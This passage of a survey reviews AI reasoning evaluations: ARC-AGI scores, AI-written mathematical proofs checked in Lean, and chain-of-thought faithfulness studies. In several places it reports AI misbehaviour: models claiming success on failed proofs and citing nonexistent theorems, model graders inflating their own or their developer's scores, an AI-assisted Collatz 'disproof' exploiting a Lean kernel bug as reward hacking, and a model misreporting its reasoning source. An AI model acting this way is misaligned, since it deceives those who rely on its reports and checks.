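ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, often with several steps. People take about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds on one of the originals. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's competition with 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline on open-source AI, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

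ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

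The score depends on efficiency. For each completed level it is roughly

(h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions that a fairly good first-time human player needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed just the first level of every game, with twice the human number of actions, would score 1.7%. All the leading models scored below 1% at launch, so they were making almost no progress.

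| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model loses its chain of thought after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote. The other preserves the reasoning and summarises the older parts of long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Chollet accepts such settings if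 a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra had a near-perfect score and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model wrote logical rules describing how unfamiliar games worked and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This is strong evidence that models can now work out unstated rules by experiment.

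It is less clear how much practice the models needed beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training data covered the first two versions extensively, whether or not the developers intended this. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. In one chain of thought, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the codes. Chollet set out to measure how well a system learns a skill from a few examples. A model that has practised on millions of puzzles may solve a new one from three examples, but it learned the skill during that practice.

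The same doubt applies to the games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but no one can tell from the test what data Anthropic used.

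### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

A group led by Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute has long argued that scores on these puzzles need closer examination. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse on ConceptARC puzzles presented as images than as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 ConceptARC problems. Each model had to produce the grid and state the rule in words. In the text version, a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The researchers also had grids and rules from an earlier experiment with people, who had seen only images.

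The researchers graded each rule by hand as intended, unintended but fitting the examples, or wrong. For the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, Claude stated the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, settle ties by colour number and remove the first two. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid in the test. o3's rule, to delete all the smallest shapes, did not fit the examples. When four researchers graded 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

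The table shows the results when the models could run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids from text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rules from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, and about another 19% came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to grade. If all the rules behind that 19% were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since people mentioned objects and shapes in their gradable rules far more often than the models did, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. Still, the true gap between people and o3 could be smaller than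 the measured gap of about 20 percentage points.

### How accuracy can be too high or too low

In another puzzle, the input is a strip of colours, written as numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This produced the correct grid. For example, if the strip is 1, 4, 7, each number occurs once and the second smallest is 4, which is also in the middle. If the order were 4, 1, 7, the rule would still give 4, but the correct answer would be 1.

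A benchmark that checks only grids would count Claude's answer as evidence that it understood "middle". When o3 was given the puzzles as text, its accuracy was 75.6%, but at most 55% of its answers combined a correct grid with the intended rule, so accuracy overstated how often it had found that rule.

With images the pattern reversed, and o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the problems but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a model could correctly decide to remove two shapes and still fail because its grid was a row too short. o3's grid accuracy was only 5.6% without Python and rose to 29.2% when it could use Python to process the images, so poor vision accounted for many of its failures.

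All this assumes that the stated rules reflect how the models got their answers. In over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the rule, though a model could produce a matching rule without following it. The models also did not always state the same kind of rule for the same problem. When the researchers ran 48 problems three times, a model's rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases.

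### Reasoning failure or ambiguous puzzle

Any small set of examples fits more than one rule, so a model that chooses an unintended one has not made a logical mistake. Chollet's puzzles rely on the solver preferring a simple rule about objects and positions. "Take the middle colour" is simpler than Claude's rule. But people worked from colours and the models from numbers, and with numbers it is natural to ask which is smallest. People might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from the text version, but nobody has tested this.

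The researchers reply that others had cited high scores on this same text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the shortcuts undermine that claim whatever people would do. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the difference matters in practice because, to trust a model when nobody can easily check its work, people need its right answers to come for the right reasons. A rule based on colour numbers is a reasonable guess from the examples, but it can fail if someone renumbers the colours.

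Sometimes the puzzle is at fault. In one, every grid is three cells wide and each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. Other researchers wrote a program to generate more examples, and it also produces wider grids, which it divides into three regions. This extension fits the original examples, but a solver would have no reason to expect it.

### Tests with 2026 models

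Nobody seems to have repeated the hand-grading with 2026 models. The closest follow-up is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which tested five models on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. Besides producing the usual grid, each model had to write a program for the puzzle's rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids obeyed it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

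GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got between 84% and 89% of the usual grids right. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five other tasks ranged from 21% for MiniMax M2.5 to 58% for Gemini. Claude and Kimi K2.5 both passed all five on about 38% of puzzles, although Claude's score on the usual grids was 24 percentage points higher.

Part of this drop is to be expected, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each task independently would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated one kind of task five times. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from general unreliability, and a smaller share from the change of task.

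The programs also help to separate ambiguity from error. When a model wrote a program that fitted all of a puzzle's examples and its test, but then made a mistake on another task, its mistaken answer agreed with the program 21% of the time. In those cases the model may have been following a different rule that also fitted. The other 79% of mistaken answers contradicted the program. Although the model did each task in a new conversation and could not look back at its program, ambiguity can explain only about a fifth of these mistakes.

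All five models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, passing all five tasks on between 1% and 8% of them. Lack of practice on these puzzles is one possible cause, but the new puzzles were also probably harder than the originals, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. They created 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and gave them to models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Testing a model on one grid, or even on the three that go with each original ConceptARC puzzle, can therefore overstate how well it understands a rule. But a model that knew the rule and drew each grid correctly 90%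 of the time would complete all ten only 35% of the time, so many of the failures may be slips.

At least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so most of them were solvable. The models did best on rules about position, such as finding the centre, and worst on counting, ordering and comparing objects. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and in 58% when trained on 24. More examples rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the network more practice.

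Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of abstraction inside the models. In the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules and layouts differed. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing this activity changes the model's answers, so they cannot say whether the model uses it to solve the puzzles.

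## Mathematical proofs, from the 2025 olympiads to the Riemann hypothesis

A grader has to read every step of a mathematical proof and take off marks for any that don't follow, so proofs test reasoning more directly than problems with a single number as the answer. In early 2025, models that did very well on contests that graded only the final answer could hardly prove anything at the same level of difficulty. By the end of 2026, models had settled several famous open questions, and computers had checked some of the proofs line by line.

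A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high school students, shows the difference. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2 these numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ) / 3. This gives 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 6 for k = 4. Odd values always leave a fraction, which rules them out, and even values seem to work. "All even numbers" is indeed correct, and anyone who guessed it after a few trials would get full marks in an answer-only contest. The olympiad also wants to know why even values work for every n, and no number of trials can establish that.

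### Six olympiad problems in March 2025

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release. They eventually tested 11 models, with four attempts at each problem. The graders were four experts who had been on their countries' olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum total of 42 points. Some models also graded the solutions, using the same marking scheme and a correct solution for reference.

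| Model | Points from people | Points from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January version | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

The best score is 30% of the maximum, but o3, o4-mini and the May version of R1 came out after the problems were public. Of the models already available, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did at all well, with about 25%. Seven models scored under 5%, and just one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The stronger models got most of their points on the two easiest problems.

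Yet the January version of R1 had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a score of 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME. Lower scores on the USAMO were to be expected, because students have to do well on the AIME to qualify for it. But the kinds of mistakes the models made suggest that the USAMO's difficulty was not the only reason.

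The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution, and faulty logic was the most common kind. In one solution, Claude proved a claim about one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as proved for all the coefficients. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern continued, which is enough to answer the problem about k but not to prove the answer. Gemini cited theorems that the researchers could not find, much as ChatGPT had cited nonexistent court cases in 2023. Most models were good at algebra, and all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long calculations instead of geometric insight.

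People who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

Petrov and colleagues suspect that training on final answers is partly to blame. Developers tell models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it, and models boxed answers even when a problem required only a proof. QwQ found that all even values of k satisfied the condition, but became confused about what to box and gave 2 as its final answer.

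The scores o3-mini gave show why the researchers needed human graders. It gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as people did, and gave QwQ the highest score. o4-mini graded more strictly but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

### Gold medals four months later

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is at least as hard as the USAMO. The competition's graders marked DeepMind's solutions, and OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard with a system that wrote proofs in a formal computer language, after people had translated the problems into that language. In 2025 both companies' models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the time allowed to students.

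Several things had changed since March. Both companies used unreleased models that could work on a problem for much longer. DeepMind's model could follow several approaches at once and had been trained on proofs as well as problems with checkable answers.

A change of procedure could also make a large difference. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites both DeepMind's announcement and another team's report that the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of gold. That team had the model criticise its own proofs and rewrite them until it found no more mistakes. The same model scored 25% on the USAMO without revision. The results are not directly comparable because the contests had different problems, but the model evidently had more of the necessary ideas than its first drafts suggested.

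### What Lean checks

Human graders can grade proofs for six problems, but not thousands of long proofs. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem and its proof are written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from something already proved.

The sum of two even numbers is even because if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). A proof of this in Lean must supply the number m + n and justify the equation, which it can do with a law already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The kernel would reject a proof that only tested a million pairs of even numbers or gave "trivial" as the reason.

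The check covers only the theorem as written in the code, though it does not depend on how convincing a proof sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier than the real one is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of the easier theorem.

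Code can also prove less than the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* accuses the company of overclaiming in a different announcement, about the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a million-dollar prize problem in mathematical physics. The official description of the problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes certain other properties. The validity of OpenAI's proof is not in dispute, but according to the post, the Lean code proves only the weak form.

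The kernel itself can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

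Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Either way, a model that searches for anything the checker will accept may exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a proof, which is a form of reward hacking. Using several independent checkers makes this much harder. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

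### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a model may have learned the method from something similar. This is less of a worry with open problems. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 square grid of points has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Larger grids with well-chosen spacing have slightly more pairs per point, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any exponent greater than 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

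In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture. It used a deep theorem from 1960s number theory to construct arrangements with more pairs than Erdős thought possible. Quanta Magazine reports that the model did this "in one shot". Bubeck told the magazine that the model used reasoning alone, without Lean. People chose the problem, but by this account they did not guide the model as it worked.

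Outside mathematicians checked the argument before OpenAI announced it. A complete Lean proof followed in June, written by a newer model with guidance from an OpenAI employee. The code is public in plby's *Erdos90*. The proof passed both checks, and the model had access to neither during its search, so the result is unusually good evidence that a model can write a long, original and valid argument without outside correction. It does not show how often the model can do so, because OpenAI had no reason to announce its failures. OpenAI has not released the original reasoning, only a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

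A counterexample that emerged in July, found with Anthropic's model Fable, was much easier to check. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions. To verify such a counterexample, one can calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place, since no map can then recover both. This short calculation can confirm the answer but doesn't show the reasoning that led to it, so the case is weaker evidence of how models reason than the unit distance proof is.

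### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard smooth estimate, called the logarithmic integral and written li(x), gives about 78,628, which is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for every x from 2,657 upwards is less than

√x × ln x / 8π,

or about 550 when x is a million. Computers can confirm this for a great many values of x, but only a proof can cover them all.

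Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, along with a proof of a more general version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a comment that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

The search built on earlier work by people and by AI. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, his argument depends on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different new result along the way. Alpöge's timeline for the successful attempt starts on 6 October, with OpenAI's announcement about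 a determinant related to Stepanov's argument, and ends on 16 November.

Alpöge chose the approach. He had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. A long chain of mathematical transformations replaced Stepanov's technique, and Claude worked out how many transformations were needed. A sum over the first X whole numbers needs about √X of them, so a sum over the first million needs about a thousand. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

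The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, because a written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They based this on four checks:

1. The theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of it that specialists had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
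3. The code proves that theorem and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The check compiled all 175,187 files and listed the axioms on which the theorems depend. The list matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an assumption. It contained only Lean's three standard axioms. The nanoda checker also found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on.

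Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept that the hypothesis is true, but understanding why it is true will take longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with help from three companies' models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted. The new proof is less than a two-hundredth the length of Claude's first, which was valid but extremely roundabout.

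Claude cannot have recalled this proof, because none existed before. It did use many published theorems, as any mathematician would, and choosing and connecting them fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as search. But the certified code doesn't show how reliable each step of that search was. As with pass@k, a model that proves each small result correctly only one time in five can still prove nearly all of them if it has 20 attempts at each and a checker rejects its failures. The finished proof will contain no errors despite the many failed attempts. Claude's success rate may have been far higher than one in five, but Alpöge recalls a good deal of confusion along the way, and he was there to redirect the work.

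### Errors that models can recognise but still make

The papers OpenAI released in October give some idea of how models do without a formal check. Around 400 of the 722 came with no Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of these because of a sign error. This small total includes only mistakes found within a few weeks, in papers that few people can have read closely.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou looked for errors more systematically, using problems in elementary logic. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 kinds of task, such as writing a proof, checking one and filling in a missing step. The problems use abstract symbols, so knowing a lot of mathematics does not help, and the proofs are at most a few pages long. A program checks each proof, ignores small errors in notation and finds the first real mistake.

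ProofGrid's results differ sharply from those of tests that check only the final answer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87% and 92% on MATH 500, a set of problems with short answers. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. These models date from 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou report rapid progress since, though no model has solved the hardest tasks. They also found that leading models often planned a proof well but made mistakes carrying it out, as models did with the Tower of Hanoi.

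The models could recognise many of these mistakes themselves. For example, a model told that "A or B" is true and that A is true might conclude in the middle of a proof that B is false. This is invalid because both could be true. If asked about that step alone, the same model may correctly answer that it does not follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability, and they found a high level of it even in the best models. A person under pressure can make the same kind of mistake, so it does not prove that the model lacks the rule. But a model's correct judgement about a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule in a longer argument.

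Models also had trouble justifying their judgements. Some explanations contradicted themselves, some changed the standard for a correct step partway through, and some began with one verdict and ended with the opposite. Grading only the verdict, "valid" or "invalid", would not reveal these faults, just as grading only the final answer in a contest does not reveal a bad proof.

The gap between judging and writing proofs helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it criticised its own drafts. A model that can spot a bad step in isolation can remove some of its own errors, but it cannot be relied on to find them all. The generous grades o3-mini gave show how badly a model can misjudge a whole proof. Asking a model how sure it is does not solve the problem either. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence, many were much more confident than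 their accuracy justified.

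## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid however the model found it. Most chains of thought have no such checker, and people also read them to learn how the model got its answer. Whether the steps are valid, whether the answer depends on them, and whether they report what led the model to it are separate questions. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* gives an invented example. A model fails to solve a hard problem, but the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The arithmetic is valid and the answer seems to depend on it, but the model misreports where it got the numbers.

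### Why writing steps can help

Written steps let a model work out each result from the one before, so it is not limited to what a fixed number of layers can work out in a single pass. For example, suppose five cups stand in a row with a different coin under each, and someone reads out a list of swaps. A person or a model can find where every coin ends up by writing down the order after each swap and using it to work out the next.

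*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what written steps add to an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with input length. The numbers below illustrate this for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Written steps | Growth with input length | What the transformer can do |
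|---|---|---|
| None | – | Tasks that split into parts it can do side by side, such as counting |
| About 10 | Logarithmic | Little more |
| About 1,000 | Linear | Follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the order of the coins |
| About 1,000,000 | Quadratic | Tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |

If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for efficient computation. The limits in the first two rows depend on widely believed but unproved assumptions about computation. The last two rows mean that a network with those abilities exists, but training may not find it.

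He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved a related limit that applies to any given transformer, however it was trained. They tested it on a problem equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Small networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1.7%, the same as guessing. Networks trained to answer without steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

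The researchers also described the rotations in words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that anyone can download. When it wrote steps, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without them, it was never right more than 3% of the time. A two-layer network trained on the task could follow eight rotations, so the number of layers cannot explain Qwen's failure. Qwen probably needed the steps to look up one rotation at a time in the prompt. In practice, a model may need written steps long before it reaches the theoretical limit.

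### Dots instead of steps

Extra tokens might help even if they mean nothing, because the network does some computation at every token. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman of New York University tested this with a number puzzle in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The model is given a list of number pairs and must decide whether any three of them add up to a pair in which both numbers end in zero. For (0, 1), (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7), the answer is yes, because the last three add up to (10, 10).

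They trained a small network of 34 million parameters on such puzzles. With a row of dots before the answer, it was right every time. Without the dots it did much worse on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The network could use the dots by adding two of the inputs at each dot and then looking for a third that completes the sum. These additions do not depend on one another, so the network can do them all in one run.

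Dots would not help with the coins under the cups, where each order depends on the one before. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result into the next run. The network also learned to use dots only if its training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. It did not learn the method from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues note that in earlier tests by others, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

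Newer models do gain some accuracy from filler text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test on 907 fairly easy competition math problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 first. Rows of dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as counting. The model solved 90.6% when it could write a chain of thought, so filler provided only about an eighth of the benefit of real steps. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%.

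### What models can do without steps

These tests also show roughly how hard a problem a model can solve without written steps. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a typical AIME qualifier three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times, so they are less reliable than METR's measurements of people. The result also can't be compared with METR's time horizons, because models use written steps and tools on METR's tasks.

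The problems had to be obscure. On older AIME problems and the widely used MATH set, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without writing any steps, and it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. This strongly suggests that the problems were in its training data, since a model working out the answers should do worse on harder ones.

Redwood Research tested models on questions that combine two or three facts. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the newer Opus 4.5 did worse. A model that answers "radon" may have found the number 86 without writing it, so a step missing from the text may still have happened inside the network.

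### Mazes with the wrong steps

If only the number of tokens mattered, a model might do as well with irrelevant steps as with correct ones. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in a group at Arizona State University that includes Kambhampati, tested this in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small networks from scratch to find a path through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The training text for each maze gave a standard search algorithm's record of the squares it considered and their distances from the start and the goal, followed by the path. For other networks, they paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

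Each network trained on 500,000 mazes. A program then checked both the paths and the records that the networks wrote for new mazes.

| Training text | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Correct paths that came with a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – | – |
| Correct record and path | 79.9% | 56.2% | 97.7% and 81.1% |
| Swapped record and path | 83.3% | 89.1% | 0% |

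The networks trained on swapped records did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, although their records were never valid. As the researchers swapped more of the records, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistent training text matters more than correct steps.

On cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati's group draws on these experiments to argue against describing a model's intermediate text as thinking.

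The results show that a network can gain a great deal from text whose meaning is irrelevant to the problem. A network trained on relevant steps may still use them, since the two kinds of network may have learned different methods. The results are also consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal, because the answer is a path that the network writes one move at a time, so it can keep computing as it answers. It could not do this for a question with a one-word answer. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes, but that model is still far smaller than R1.

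### Removing and altering steps

A more direct test is to change the steps that a reasoning model has written for an ordinary problem. He et al. let four open models finish their chains of thought, then altered the text and made the models answer immediately. The models clearly needed something in the text, because replacing the whole chain with filler reduced accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on 500 MATH problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points.

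The models may have needed only the last part of the chain. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. With only the first half of its chain on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems right, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. A model can do well on this test by finding the sentence that contains the answer, so the test doesn't show which earlier steps helped produce that sentence.

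Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, for example from 12 to 13, stopped the model at that point and measured how probable its original answer still was. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test matters because an intact earlier step may contain the same information. The score is the average size of the two effects:

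score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

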